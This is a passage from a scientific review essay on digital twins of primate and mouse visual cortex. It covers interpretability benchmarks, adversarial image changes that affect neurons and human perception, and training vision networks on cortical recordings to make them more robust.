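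They then compressed it into models with comparable accuracy and about 5,000 times fewer parameters, roughly 12,000 each. Networks for V1 and IT also compressed well. One way to make a small model is to train it on a large model's predictions instead of on the recordings, which provides as many examples as needed. *Integrative characterization of the topography of V4 neural codes* used a V4 twin made this way. A large "teacher" network labelled many images to train a compact "student", which its builders then adjusted using the recordings.

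Cowley and colleagues found that their compact models had similar early filters. Each model became selective at a later stage, which they call consolidation, by combining the shared features in its own way. They traced this stage in a model neuron that detects dots and formed a hypothesis about the circuit that real dot-selective V4 neurons might use. Such neurons may matter because eyes are, in effect, dots, as the article in Neuroscience News points out. The eye-like V4 neuron in *Letting the neural code speak* may be a similar case, although that paper explains only what kind of image the neuron prefers.

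Compact models would make good test cases for interpretability methods. A researcher could work through the small network by hand, run an automated method on it, and compare the two accounts. Either account would be much less certain as a description of V4, because compression preserves a model's outputs but can change how it computes them. The small network may use a shortcut that neither the large network nor the monkey uses. In Pecchia's *Small models, big insights into vision*, Matt Smith, one of the researchers, claims only that small models help scientists build intuition and develop hypotheses to test in the lab.

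### Sparse autoencoders and models of the brain

Linear probes, which showed that equally accurate mouse twins can differ inside, are one of the AI interpretability tools that Mineault and colleagues hoped to see applied to twins. Two studies from 2025 used sparse autoencoders on related models:

- *Beyond Black Boxes* (2025) put one inside POYO+, a transformer trained on recordings from 256 mice. POYO+ works in the opposite direction from a sensory twin, taking in neural activity and predicting things such as running speed and pupil position.
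- *Sparse Autoencoders Bridge The Deep Learning Model and The Brain* (2025) extracted features from image-recognition networks and looked for voxels in human brain scans that responded to the same pictures. A voxel averages over many thousands of neurons, so a match says little about any one cell.

Applying a sparse autoencoder to the core of a twin would produce unusually precise predictions. The Stanford mouse twin predicts a response of exp(*h*·*w* + *b*) from the core features *h*, the neuron's readout weights *w* and its bias *b*. If an autoencoder rewrites *h* as a sum of features *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + …, the prediction becomes

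*r* ≈ exp(*z*₁(*d*₁·*w*) + *z*₂(*d*₂·*w*) + … + *b*)

with any constant from the autoencoder absorbed into *b*. Each feature therefore multiplies the response by a known amount. If a feature has a strength of 2 and *d*·*w* is 0.35, it multiplies the predicted response by exp(0.7), or about 2. A researcher who had labelled that feature "fine vertical stripes" could look for images that differ mainly in fine vertical stripes and check whether the real neuron's firing doubles.

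The same formula implies that any two autoencoders that accurately rebuild *h* will predict the same response to every image, even if they divide it into completely different features. Recordings could therefore show that a label is wrong, but, like the standard scores for language models, they could not show which set of features is right.

### Networks with known circuits

The main alternative is to build a network whose inner workings are known from the start. The tool Tracr does this by translating a short program into the weights of a transformer. InterpBench is a collection of such transformers, retrained so that their weights look more natural while each component keeps its assigned function.

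*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents as interpreters on 84 of these networks, with 163 labelled components. One network computes the fraction of letters so far that are "x", using one component to mark every x and another to average the marks. The agent is given a few inputs and outputs and told which components matter. It observes a component, proposes a role for it, and tests that hypothesis by altering the component's activity. If the test fails, it tries another.

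The best of four language models chose the right one of five role labels for 79% of components. Always choosing the most common label would have scored 44%. Written descriptions did worse, scoring at most 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1. The stronger models usually started with sensible hypotheses but failed later because their tests were incomplete or their code was broken. Researchers could not have learned most of this from a twin, because nobody knows what each of its components is supposed to do.

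Artificial data can provide the same kind of answer for sparse autoencoders. Korznikov and colleagues created 3,200 random features, mixed about 20 at a time into a list of 100 numbers, and tested whether four types of autoencoder could recover them. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real networks, all four captured about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features and the best recovered 43%. Without the list of true features, the 71% figure would have suggested that all four worked well. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, built a larger test with correlated and hierarchical features, and found a type of autoencoder that improved its reconstructions without learning the true features. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses their data to check other benchmarks, because the true quality of an autoencoder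 can be calculated only when the features are known.

For questions about mechanism, the InterpBench circuits and the artificial data provide much better ground truth than a twin can, but people designed the answers. The circuits average about two components each, and the artificial data rest on the assumption that a network's activity is a sum of separate features. A method could do well on both and still fail on a large model that works differently. A visual neuron is at least a natural system that nobody designed to suit the method.

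But a method's performance on visual neurons may not predict its performance on language models. Text has no counterpart to rotating an image through every angle, and many features in a language model concern abstract ideas that no V1 neuron represents. A method that describes stripe widths poorly might describe legal vocabulary very well. Still, there is some reason to expect lessons to transfer, because the general approach in both fields is to collect the inputs that most strongly activate a neuron or feature and have a language model summarise them. Researchers could test this by ranking several methods on twins and on language models with known circuits, and checking whether the rankings agree.

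Researchers could also combine the two kinds of ground truth by writing formulas for artificial neurons, adding realistic noise, and training a twin on the simulated responses. They would then know both how each neuron responds and how it computes that response, so they could count how often a twin gives the right output but computes it differently. The study of bipartite invariance did a similar test on a small scale, using its search on simulated simple and complex cells.

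## Image changes that alter what monkeys and people see

Researchers who plan to copy robustness from the brain assume that brains resist the small image changes that fool artificial networks. This was hard to test fairly because an attacker calculates such changes from a network's weights, and nobody has the equivalent for a brain. With a digital twin, researchers can design changes that target an animal's own neurons. Experiments since 2020 suggest that primate vision is much harder to fool than an ordinary artificial network, but that single neurons in the inferior temporal (IT) cortex are about as easy to disturb as units in an adversarially trained network.

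### Measuring the size of a change

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, one each for the red, green and blue in every pixel. Screens usually store each number as a level from 0 to 255, which researchers rescale to run from 0 to 1. The L-infinity size of a change is the largest change to any one number. The L2 size is

L2 = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + δ₃² + …)

where each δ is the change to one number. If every number changes by 2 levels, each δ is 2/255, or 0.0078. The L-infinity size is then 0.0078 and the L2 size is 0.0078 × √150,528, or about 3. Turning a single black pixel white gives a smaller L2 size, 1.73, but the largest possible L-infinity size, 1. An L2 limit therefore allows a few big changes, while an L-infinity limit allows small changes everywhere.

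The L2 sizes below are for images of 224 by 224 pixels. For comparison, the typical L2 distance between two unrelated photographs is about 130, according to *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023).

### Making human faces look like monkey faces

In *Fooling the primate brain with minimal, targeted image manipulation* (2020), Yuan, Xiao and colleagues recorded face-selective neurons in the IT cortex of two macaques. They fitted a network to 22 of these neurons in one monkey, then altered pictures of human faces until its predicted responses resembled those to monkey faces. They also tried methods that needed no neural data, such as blending in a real monkey face or applying CycleGAN, a network that converts one kind of picture into another.

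To score the results, the researchers trained a classifier to tell human from monkey faces using the neurons' responses. It was correct about 98% of the time on unaltered pictures. At the largest change tested, an L2 size of about 43, it classified as monkeys 19% of the pictures designed using the neural model and 21% of those made with CycleGAN.

The monkeys only had to keep their eyes on the screen, so the evidence about behaviour comes from people. When people categorised the same pictures, with a second to look at each, the best version of the neural method made them answer "monkey" 64% of the time. Untargeted distortions of the same size, such as blur, did so at most 14% of the time. A model of a few monkey neurons can therefore help to mislead people, although simple blending worked better for turning monkey faces into human ones and for making people see faces in noise.

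Changes designed to fool a group of 14 standard networks had almost no effect on the neurons or on people. Yuan and colleagues estimated that the networks' threshold was over 100 times lower than that of primates, but they measured it in mean squared error, which exaggerates the gap because it squares every change. In L2 terms, the networks' threshold was about 11 to 19 times lower. The researchers acknowledge that even this is probably an overestimate, because they could search for weaknesses much more thoroughly in a network than in a brain.

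### Single neurons in IT

Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) tested much smaller changes in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*. They recorded from 21 sites in the IT cortex of one macaque, with each site picking up several neurons. Their twin's core began as an adversarially trained ResNet-50. For each site, they used the twin to find the small change to a photograph that should alter the response most. They showed the monkey the original and altered photographs, retrained the twin on the results, and repeated this with new photographs over six days. By the last day, changes with an L2 size of 1 shifted the responses 2.7 times as much as on the second day.

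They defined a site's sensitivity as

sensitivity = average of max |*r*(*x*) − *r*(*x* + δ)| / *σ*

where *r*(*x*) is the response to photograph *x*, the maximum is over all changes δ up to a given L2 size, and *σ* is the standard deviation of the site's responses to ordinary photographs. If *σ* is 20 spikes a second and the worst change typically moves the response by 10, the sensitivity is 0.5. Dividing by *σ* makes it possible to compare neurons with artificial units.

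Units near the output of a standard ResNet-50 were about ten times as sensitive as the IT sites, but units at the same stage of two adversarially trained networks were slightly less sensitive than the IT sites. The comparison understates the IT sites' sensitivity because the researchers attacked the networks using their exact weights but could attack the brain only through an imperfect twin.

On average, a change with an L2 size of about 4 made a single site respond as strongly to a photograph from its least preferred category as to one from its favourite. At a size of 10, firing reached 310 spikes a second, compared with 216 for the favourite category, and the altered photographs usually didn't resemble that category. In a separate test, 50 people tried to tell whether two photographs shown in quick succession were identical. When one had a change of size 1, they were right 51% of the time,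 compared with 50% by chance.

This is strong evidence, though from only one animal, that IT neurons can respond to changes too small to see. However, it compares parts of two systems, and a system can make reliable decisions even when its individual parts are easy to disturb.

### Steering several neurons at once

*Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues, 2025) describes a follow-up with three macaques. The researchers altered photographs to try to change the activity of about ten IT sites in a pattern chosen in advance. They recorded responses to some 10,000 photographs on one day, fitted a twin overnight, and tested the altered photographs the next day. The search for alterations rewarded changes in the chosen pattern and penalised any other change in the sites' activity.

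At one site, unaltered photographs produced between 54 and 294 spikes a second, while versions altered to excite it averaged 514. The other recorded sites changed little. With more complicated target patterns, activity moved by 2.7 standard deviations in the intended direction, roughly two and a half times as far as in unintended ones. The researchers also wrote the letters "MIT" into the sites' activity, one column of the pattern at a time. The twin predicted larger and cleaner effects than the monkeys showed, so it did not fully capture how these neurons respond.

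To the researchers, the altered photographs looked almost identical to the originals, but they did not test whether the monkeys, or people, saw any difference. As in the earlier V4 experiments, the activity of neurons that the electrodes did not record may also have changed.

### Brief glimpses and slight biases in people

Most experiments on people have used ordinary image-recognition networks, with no brain recordings. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) designed image changes to fool ten networks at once, reasoning that weaknesses common to all ten might also exist in people. They blurred the networks' input as the eye blurs the edges of a scene. They showed the images to 38 people for about 65 milliseconds, followed by flashing patterns that cut short further processing.

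The changes shifted each pixel value by up to 32 levels, enough for people to notice. People made more mistakes than when the researchers flipped the same changes upside down before adding them to the images, so reduced image quality alone probably doesn't explain the mistakes. In another test, both answers were wrong. For example, a participant might see an aeroplane and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". Participants tended to choose the answer that the changes were designed to make the networks give.

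*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) removed the time limit from the cat and dog task. People then generally recognised the original object, but they still made errors on 13.5% of the altered images, compared with 8.9% of the flipped controls. Some of the extra errors may have come from changes that covered up important details.

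Veerabadran and colleagues therefore designed a test that used small changes and unlimited viewing time. Participants compared two altered copies of one photograph and chose, for example, which looked more like a cat. In the strictest version, the photograph showed neither a cat nor a truck, and the researchers had altered one copy towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". Participants chose the more cat-like copy in some blocks of trials and the more truck-like copy in others, so someone who always picked the more distorted copy would show no overall bias.

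With changes of at most 2 levels, people chose the networks' favoured copy 52% of the time, compared with 85.3% for a network that the researchers hadn't used to design the changes. The human bias was tiny but statistically reliable across 389 people, and it grew with larger changes. Even at 16 levels, people asked to name the object rarely got it wrong.

Forced choices like these can exaggerate how alike people and networks are. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* found that people can often predict the label a machine will give a strange image, including patterns that look like television static. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* attributed much of this agreement to educated guesses from superficial features such as colour, and found that agreement fell to near chance with stricter controls. Veerabadran and colleagues' controls rule out some kinds of guessing,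 but their result shows only that the changes can influence a choice when people have almost nothing else to base it on.

### Large shifts in what people report

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo obtained much stronger effects by using adversarially trained networks to design the image changes. They showed 119 people animal photographs for 200 milliseconds each and asked them to pick one of nine categories, such as dog, bird or crab. When the changes had an L2 norm of 30, about 90% of answers no longer matched the original animal. When the researchers designed changes to produce a particular wrong answer, people gave that answer 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance.

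At the same size, changes designed on a standard network had almost no effect, and blending in a photograph of the target animal had almost none either. The results barely varied with how long people saw the images, from 100 to 800 milliseconds. The changes still had to be about twice as large to disrupt people as much as the networks.

An L2 size of 30 isn't tiny, however. Guo and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a limit above 20 is enough to fool people by pasting a small object into the picture. Two photographs typically differ by 130, so a limit of 30 is enough to replace (30/130)², or about 5%, of one photograph with part of another. If a network draws dog-like features into a picture of a frog, someone who answers "dog" may not be making a mistake. The surprising result is how efficiently the network found features that people recognise.

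The table shows the main results on the same scale. I converted the figures for Yuan and colleagues and for Veerabadran and colleagues from their original units.

| Effect | Study | L2 size of change |
|---|---|---|
| Standard networks label half of altered human faces as monkeys | Yuan and colleagues | About 2 |
| People favour the targeted copy 52% of the time | Veerabadran and colleagues | At most 3 |
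| An IT site responds to its least preferred category as it does to its favourite | Guo and colleagues | About 4 |
| People choose the targeted animal 60% of the time | Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo | 30 |
| People label half of altered human faces as monkeys | Yuan and colleagues | About 42 |

The tasks differ too much for exact comparisons, but shifting people's answers this far took a change roughly ten times as large as the one needed to bias a choice between two nearly identical images. The figures for people and neurons are upper limits on the change needed, because a better model might find smaller changes that have the same effect. Each person may also have weaknesses of their own that no experiment has found, since nobody can search an individual's brain the way an attacker searches a network.

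### Robust networks match people only in part

Adversarially trained networks are good guides to what misleads people. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they are also good models of human vision, using 1,008 images designed to make two such networks disagree. The researchers used a generator of object-like pictures to search for images that, for example, one network confidently labelled a lion and the other a race car. Sixty people then chose between the two labels.

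People mostly agreed with each other, and the majority answer of the other participants predicted an individual's choice about 86% of the time. Each of the four networks matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time. Their average had to be 50% because there were two possible answers and the two networks being compared always disagreed, so exactly one matched each person's choice. None of the four networks was clearly more human-like than the others, but the experiment can't measure how human-like they are in general.

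The researchers got a fairer measure from 17 other robust networks that they had not used to design the images. These networks agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Networks that scored higher on standard tests of robustness didn't agree with people any more often. Adversarial training teaches a network to give the same answer when an ordinary photograph is changed slightly, but gives it little guidance about where the boundaries between categories should be.

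Robustness also matters when researchers choose a core for a twin. McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025), in *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes*, fitted readouts from a range of networks to brain scans of people viewing photographs. The resulting models were about equally accurate, but an invisible image change of size 5 could push a standard-core model's predicted response for a face-selective area to an extreme. Predictions from models with adversarially trained cores changed much less. Changes designed for one standard model often failed to affect another, so weak points found by searching a single model could be specific to that model.

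McNeal and Ratan Murty treat the steadier models as more brain-like, partly because people can't see the changes. Guo and colleagues' results weaken that argument, since IT neurons respond to changes that people can't detect. A voxel's response might still stay steady because it averages over so many neurons, but McNeal and Ratan Murty didn't scan anyone viewing the altered images.

### How perception can be steadier than neurons

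Guo and colleagues suggested two ways to reconcile sensitive neurons with stable vision. Perception might be less robust than it seems, or the brain might correct the errors, either across the population of IT neurons or in a later area.

The human experiments partly support the idea that perception is less robust than it seems. People's answers shift when a good model guides the image changes, but usually only when those changes are much larger than the ones that disturb single neurons. So something must still keep small disturbances from changing what people see.

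One possibility is that a change designed for one neuron hardly affects the rest. If a later area averages the activity of 100 neurons, and an altered image shifts one of them by 3 standard deviations, the average shifts by only 0.03 standard deviations. The 2025 monkey experiments showed that a change can be this selective, at least among the few sites recorded. But they also shifted activity at several sites together, apparently without changing how the photograph looked. Gaziv and colleagues suggest that many different states of IT may produce the same percept. To test this, researchers would have to measure what an animal sees while they shift its IT activity.

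Randomness in neurons' responses might also help brains resist adversarial changes to images. *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception* (2021) found that adding noise to networks' internal responses made them harder to attack, partly because the responses to original and altered inputs overlapped. The noise could also reduce accuracy on unaltered inputs. So far this explanation has been tested in artificial networks for vision and hearing, not by changing the noise in a brain.

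Elsayed and colleagues proposed that their image changes worked mainly in brief glimpses because, given more time, feedback within the visual system lets people correct a first impression. They also acknowledged that changes designed on networks without feedback may be the wrong ones for a brain that has time to use it. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo's results fit the second explanation better, because their more effective changes worked just as well at 800 milliseconds as at 100. Extra viewing time alone therefore doesn't protect people, though feedback may still contribute.

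### What robustness should mean for an AI system

These results imply that an AI system meant to see as people do should ignore the image changes that people ignore and respond to those that alter what people see. A network whose answer stayed the same for every image change up to an L2 size of 30 would contradict most human viewers on many of Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo's images. Standard robustness scores don't measure this agreement with people, so engineers would have to check it against human judgements.

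Guo and colleagues' findings also make it less likely that copying single IT neurons would improve on adversarial training. If people's extra stability comes from how the brain combines those neurons' signals, a network trained to match the neurons one at a time might not acquire it. Training on the joint activity of many neurons might capture more of that stability.

### Helping and manipulating viewers

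The same methods can make images easier to understand. *L-WISE* (Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues, 2024) used adversarially trained networks to teach people to recognise moth species, skin lesions and abnormal colon tissue. The networks estimated how hard each training image would be for people to classify and exaggerated the features that distinguished its category. Learners began with easier, strongly enhanced images and moved on to harder, less altered ones.

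On new, unaltered images, these learners' margin above chance was 33% to 72% larger than that of people who had trained on random, unaltered images. For example, if chance is 25% and the comparison group scores 50%, these learners would score 58% to 68%. Their training also took 20% to 23% less time. The learners were novices, so the study doesn't show whether the method would help experienced doctors.

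Someone could also use these methods to influence people without their consent. Elsayed and colleagues warned in 2018 that a subtly altered photograph might make a politician seem less trustworthy. Veerabadran and colleagues add that even a weak effect could matter across a large population, because software can produce the changes automatically. A bias of two percentage points would alter 20,000 choices among a million people. But Veerabadran and colleagues measured that bias when people compared two nearly identical pictures and had little else to guide them, whereas voters have many other reasons for their choices. They also tested resemblance to objects and animals, and say it is unknown whether similar changes can affect trust.

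Stronger effects currently require larger changes. Yuan and colleagues tested changes of roughly 21 to 43, a range Guo and colleagues describe as clearly visible. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo's strongest results fall within this range. A manipulator willing to make visible changes could use ordinary photo editing instead.

Directly controlling a viewer's neurons is further off. Gaziv and colleagues suggest that screens or augmented-reality glasses could one day show such image changes, perhaps for beneficial purposes. But their method relied on electrodes implanted in the animal viewing the images, and the twin predicted that no single change would work for every image. A device would therefore have to calculate a new change each time the viewer's eyes moved. Without brain recordings, a manipulator would have to use changes that work on people in general, and ordinary adversarially trained networks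 can already design those without a twin.

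## Training vision networks on cortical responses to make them robust

To copy robustness from a brain, researchers use neural regularization: while a network learns to label images, they penalise it when its internal responses differ from recorded brain responses. The total loss is

*L* = *L*(task) + *α* × *L*(brain)

where *L*(task) measures mistakes in labelling, *L*(brain) measures the mismatch with the brain, and *α* sets how much the mismatch counts. With *α* at 0, this is ordinary training. If *α* is too high, the network imitates the cortex at the expense of its actual job.

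Since 2019, researchers have trained vision networks on cortical recordings from mice, monkeys and people to make the networks more robust. The resulting networks usually handle altered images better than ordinary networks do, but adversarial training has done better where researchers have compared the two methods.

### Comparing a network with a brain

A network's units don't correspond to particular neurons, so researchers can't simply subtract one set of responses from the other. Li, Brendel and colleagues (2019), in *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines*, instead compared which images each system treats as similar. For each image, they listed the responses of all the neurons and subtracted each neuron's average over all images. They then calculated the cosine similarity of every pair of images,

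*S* = (*a*·*b*) / (|*a*||*b*|)

where *a* and *b* are the two lists. A value of 1 means that the images produce the same pattern of activity, 0 that the patterns are unrelated, and −1 that they are opposite. Suppose one image raises two neurons by 3 and 4 spikes above their averages, and another raises them by 4 and 3. The similarity is (12 + 12)/(5 × 5), or 0.96. If a third image raises the first neuron by 4 and lowers the second by 3, its similarity to the first image is 0.

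Li and colleagues made the same calculation for the network's features and penalised the difference:

*L*(brain) = [arctanh *S*(network) − arctanh *S*(brain)]²

The arctanh function stretches the scale near 1 and −1, which increases the penalty for errors there. The penalty is 0.43 when the network gives 0.86 and the brain gives 0.96, but only 0.01 when the network gives 0.10 and the brain gives 0.

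Another common measure, centered kernel alignment (CKA), compares all the pairs at once:

CKA = Σ *K*ᵢⱼ*B*ᵢⱼ / √(Σ *K*ᵢⱼ² × Σ *B*ᵢⱼ²)

Here *K*ᵢⱼ is the dot product of the network's centred responses to images *i* and *j*, and *B*ᵢⱼ is the same quantity for the brain. CKA is therefore the cosine similarity between the two tables of similarities, and it equals 1 when the tables are proportional. On both measures, a network can match the brain while spreading information across its units differently, provided it represents the same images as similar.

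### Mouse V1, with a twin to remove the noise

Li and colleagues recorded about 8,000 V1 neurons at a time in mice that viewed 5,100 greyscale photographs, 5,000 of them only once. Similarities calculated from single responses correlated at just 0.39 with those calculated from averaged repeats, which made them a poor target for training. The researchers therefore trained a small convolutional twin on the recordings and calculated the similarities from its predictions, which raised the correlation to 0.73.

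They averaged the twins' similarities over eight recording sessions and used the averages to train a ResNet-18 network on greyscale CIFAR-10. The network could match the mouse similarities at any of five layers, and training usually favored a single, fairly early layer.

This network labelled about 50% of the test images correctly when the researchers added heavy random noise to them, compared with about 20% for an ordinary network. Training on the raw recordings instead of the twin's predictions helped much less. This difference is probably the best evidence that a twin is useful for copying robustness and is more than a convenient summary of the data.

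The team also measured the smallest change that made each network mislabel an image. The table gives the median L2 size of that change for each kind of training, with pixel values from 0 to 1. CIFAR-10 images are tiny, so these sizes aren't comparable with those for full-sized photographs.

| What the network had to match | L-infinity size | L2 size |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0025 | 0.09 |
| Features of VGG-19, another network | 0.0028 | 0.11 |
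| Mouse similarities, shuffled between images | 0.0030 | 0.11 |
| Mouse similarities from the twin | 0.0034 | 0.13 |

The shuffled similarities contain no information about which images a mouse's brain treats as alike, yet training on them produced more than half of the improvement in L-infinity perturbation size and half of the improvement in L2 size. Much of the benefit against adversarial attack therefore came from adding an extra constraint of almost any kind. Li and colleagues also cite an L-infinity size of 0.029 for an adversarially trained network, more than eight times that of the network trained on mouse data.

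They reply that adversarial training protects mainly against the kind of change used in training, whereas mouse V1 is not tuned to any particular attack. They also suggest combining the two methods.

### Experiments with monkeys

Three later experiments used recordings from macaques. The table gives their gains over ordinary networks, as Mineault and colleagues list them, and includes Li and colleagues' results on noisy images for comparison.

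| Experiment | Neurons | Images shown to the animals | Test | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, 2019 | About 8,000 in mouse V1 | 5,100 photographs | Random noise | 13% to 23% |
| Dapello and colleagues, 2020 | 102 in macaque V1 | 450 textures and noise patterns | Strong adversarial attack | 18% to 37% |
| Safarani and colleagues, 2021 | 458 in macaque V1 | 24,075 photographs | 14 kinds of image corruption | 9% |
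| Dapello and colleagues, 2022 | 188 in macaque IT | 2,880 pictures of objects | Very small adversarial changes | 10% to 21% |

The different tests make it impossible to rank the methods by these gains.

In 2020, Joel Dapello and colleagues built V1-like processing directly into networks instead of training them to match recordings. They replaced the first layers with a fixed block of Gabor filters, units modelled on simple and complex cells, and random noise that imitates the variability of spiking. Only the later layers learned from images. The gains were the largest in the table, but the noise makes them harder to trust. Most attacks follow the network's gradient, and noise can misdirect a simple attack without removing the network's weakness. An attacker who averages the gradient over many runs can sometimes still find that weakness.

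In *Robust deep learning object recognition models rely on low frequency information*, Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues (2023) cited earlier defences that failed in this way and therefore excluded noisy networks from their own tests. They did not show that Dapello's networks would fail.

Follow-up studies differ on how closely such a front end needs to match V1. *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness* (2023) concludes that the match matters. But *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (2024) also improved resistance to corrupted images with a front end that imitates visual processing before the cortex, so some of the benefit may not depend on imitating the cortex itself.

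Safarani, Nix and colleagues (2021), in *Towards robust vision by multi-task learning on monkey visual cortex*, trained one network to classify images and predict the responses of V1 neurons. Both tasks shared the network's first five convolutional layers, so part of the network was itself a twin. As in the mouse study, the researchers first trained a separate twin on the recordings, then used it to predict noise-free responses to 100,000 small photographs that the monkeys had never seen.

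The network was trained only on clean images, but it outperformed an ordinary one on 9 of the 14 kinds of corruption, mainly noise, blur and digital artefacts such as compression. It did no better on simulated weather such as snow and fog. A control network trained on shuffled responses showed no improvement. When the team varied the amount of neural data used in training, the networks that predicted V1 better also tended to be more robust.

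Li and colleagues argue that a similarity target constrains a network more tightly than this kind of joint training does, because a readout can compensate for distortions in the shared features. In a 2023 study, they attacked both kinds of network. Attacks needed a change of 2.89 levels out of 255 to succeed half the time against the network trained on mouse data, compared with 1.25 against an ordinary network of the same type. The change needed was 2.46 for the network trained on monkey data and 1.84 for its ordinary counterpart. These attacks had to produce a particular wrong label, which usually takes a larger change than producing any mistake. The results don't show which training method is better, because the networks, animals and image collections all differed.

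In 2022, Dapello and colleagues used centred kernel alignment (CKA) to match a network to inferior temporal (IT) cortex. This made the network more robust, but the attacks were very small. The largest gain, 21%, was against changes with an L-infinity size of 0.001, or about a quarter of one brightness level, which is too small for an ordinary image file to store. Standard tests of adversarial defences allow changes of four or eight levels.

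### Guidance from later areas of the human brain

If the benefit came only from adding a constraint, it shouldn't matter which part of the brain supplied the data. In *Leveraging the Human Ventral Visual Stream to Improve Neural Network Robustness*, Shao, Ma and colleagues (2024) tested this with brain scans of people viewing photographs. They trained a separate model to predict activity in each of seven areas, from V1 to the temporal-occipital region near the end of the visual pathway. They then used each model's predictions to guide the training of a separate ResNet-18 to classify ImageNet photographs.

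Networks resisted adversarial attacks better when guided by regions later in the visual pathway. Guidance from V1 and V2 helped a little, V4 helped more, and the temporal-occipital region helped most. Shuffled brain responses and an untrained prediction model gave no such benefit. The same order appeared with four other attacks, when the team reused the networks' features to write image captions, and on CIFAR-100, although the gains on CIFAR-100 were smaller.

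This is stronger evidence than the mouse study that the content of the brain data matters, but it doesn't show conclusively what the networks learned. Later visual areas group images more strongly by category, so their responses may partly act as an extra, more detailed set of labels. The main comparisons were also with undefended networks, as in most of the earlier studies.

### Can responses to clean images teach robustness?

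All of these experiments used brain responses to unaltered images. It isn't obvious why matching those responses should help a network resist altered images, since the training data include no examples of a brain resisting an attack.

Mineault and colleagues studied this by replacing the brain with an artificial network they knew to be robust. They trained this "teacher" adversarially on MNIST-1D, a small artificial dataset of one-dimensional signals, and then trained "student" networks in different ways. The table shows the students' accuracy under attack with the smallest training set.

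| How the student learned | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| From labels alone | 45% |
| From labels, while matching the teacher's internal similarities on clean examples | 62% |
| By adversarial training | 68% |

Matching the teacher therefore gave about three-quarters of the improvement that adversarial training did, without showing the student any attacks. This is probably because the teacher's responses to clean examples reveal which features it relies on, so a student that copies those responses has to adopt much of the same strategy as well as reach the same answers.

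Safarani and colleagues had found something similar with photographs. They trained part of a network on corrupted images, then used its features to generate responses to clean ones. A new network trained jointly on those responses became nearly as robust as the original, though it never saw a corrupted image. So a network can in principle pass on its robustness through clean images alone.

Mineault and colleagues could read every unit in three layers of their teacher network, whereas an experimenter can record only a sample of the brain's neurons, usually from one area. When they repeated the simulation on CIFAR-10 and added noise to the teacher's responses, the benefit shrank and eventually disappeared. This fits the weak results that Li and colleagues got from raw recordings, and it is the main argument for training the network on a twin's predicted responses instead.

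A twin removes random noise but introduces systematic errors. If it fails to capture the part of a neuron's response that makes the brain robust, a network trained on its predictions can't learn that part. The simulations tested only random noise, so they don't show how much harm systematic errors would do. They also began with a teacher that was robust by construction.

The roadmap calls for recording cortical responses to adversarial images. Researchers could use these recordings to train the twin to reproduce whatever in the responses stays stable under attack.

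### Is it just a preference for coarse detail?

Spatial frequency describes how finely an image's brightness varies. Low frequencies carry broad shapes, and high frequencies carry fine texture and most pixel noise. Ordinary networks rely heavily on high frequencies, where small adversarial changes can greatly reduce their accuracy. If neural regularization only trains a network to ignore fine detail, engineers could get the same result without brain recordings.

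Li and colleagues tested this in 2023 with hybrid images, which combine the coarse structure of one photograph with the fine detail of another. As they raised the frequency dividing the two, the coarse photograph contributed more of the image and the networks became more likely to choose its label. The network trained on mouse data switched to that label when the dividing frequency reached 37% of the highest frequency the image could hold, while an ordinary network switched at 53%. Networks made robust in other ways, including adversarial training, also favoured coarse structure. Simply blurring every image before it entered a network gave some protection against both adversarial attacks and common corruptions, though too much blur reduced accuracy.

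The size of this bias depends partly on how large the experimenters displayed the images. Mouse V1 neurons prefer about 0.04 cycles of light and dark per degree of the visual field, and the photographs in the mouse study were about 67.5 degrees high, which gives 2.7 cycles per image. For the monkey study, the equivalent figures are 2.43 cycles per degree and 6.7 degrees, or about 16 cycles per image. As expected from these figures, the network trained on monkey data had a weaker preference for coarse structure.

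*Pixel-Based Similarities as an Alternative to Neural Data* (2024) proposes an even simpler substitute for mouse data, which is to compare images by their raw pixels. The resulting similarities have a correlation of 0.83 with those from the mouse's digital twin. Training a network to match the pixel similarities gave some protection against random noise and one type of adversarial attack, but not against attacks designed on a different network.

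*Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) offers the best reply, based on a re-examination of the networks guided by human brain scans. Among these networks, robustness did correlate with reliance on the lowest frequencies (0.87), but it correlated more strongly (0.98) with reliance on a middle band of 28 to 56 cycles per image that people need to recognise objects.

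The researchers then trained new networks to prefer each band directly. They scrambled the other frequencies in 30% or 50% of the training images, leaving only the chosen band informative. Networks that learned to depend on the middle band became easier to fool, despite the near-perfect correlation. Those that learned to depend on low frequencies were at best slightly more robust, even though their preferences had shifted much further than those of the brain-guided networks. Their similarity to the human brain also barely increased.

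A preference for coarse detail may therefore explain much of the mouse result, but it can't explain most of the benefit from human brain scans. Shao and colleagues suspect that the brain-guided networks are robust because they keep each category in a compact group that is easy to separate from the others. They cite their earlier finding that copying only the coarse geometry of the brain's responses reproduces the basic effect. If that explanation is right, engineers might eventually train networks to have this geometry without using brain data.

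### Robust networks resemble brains anyway

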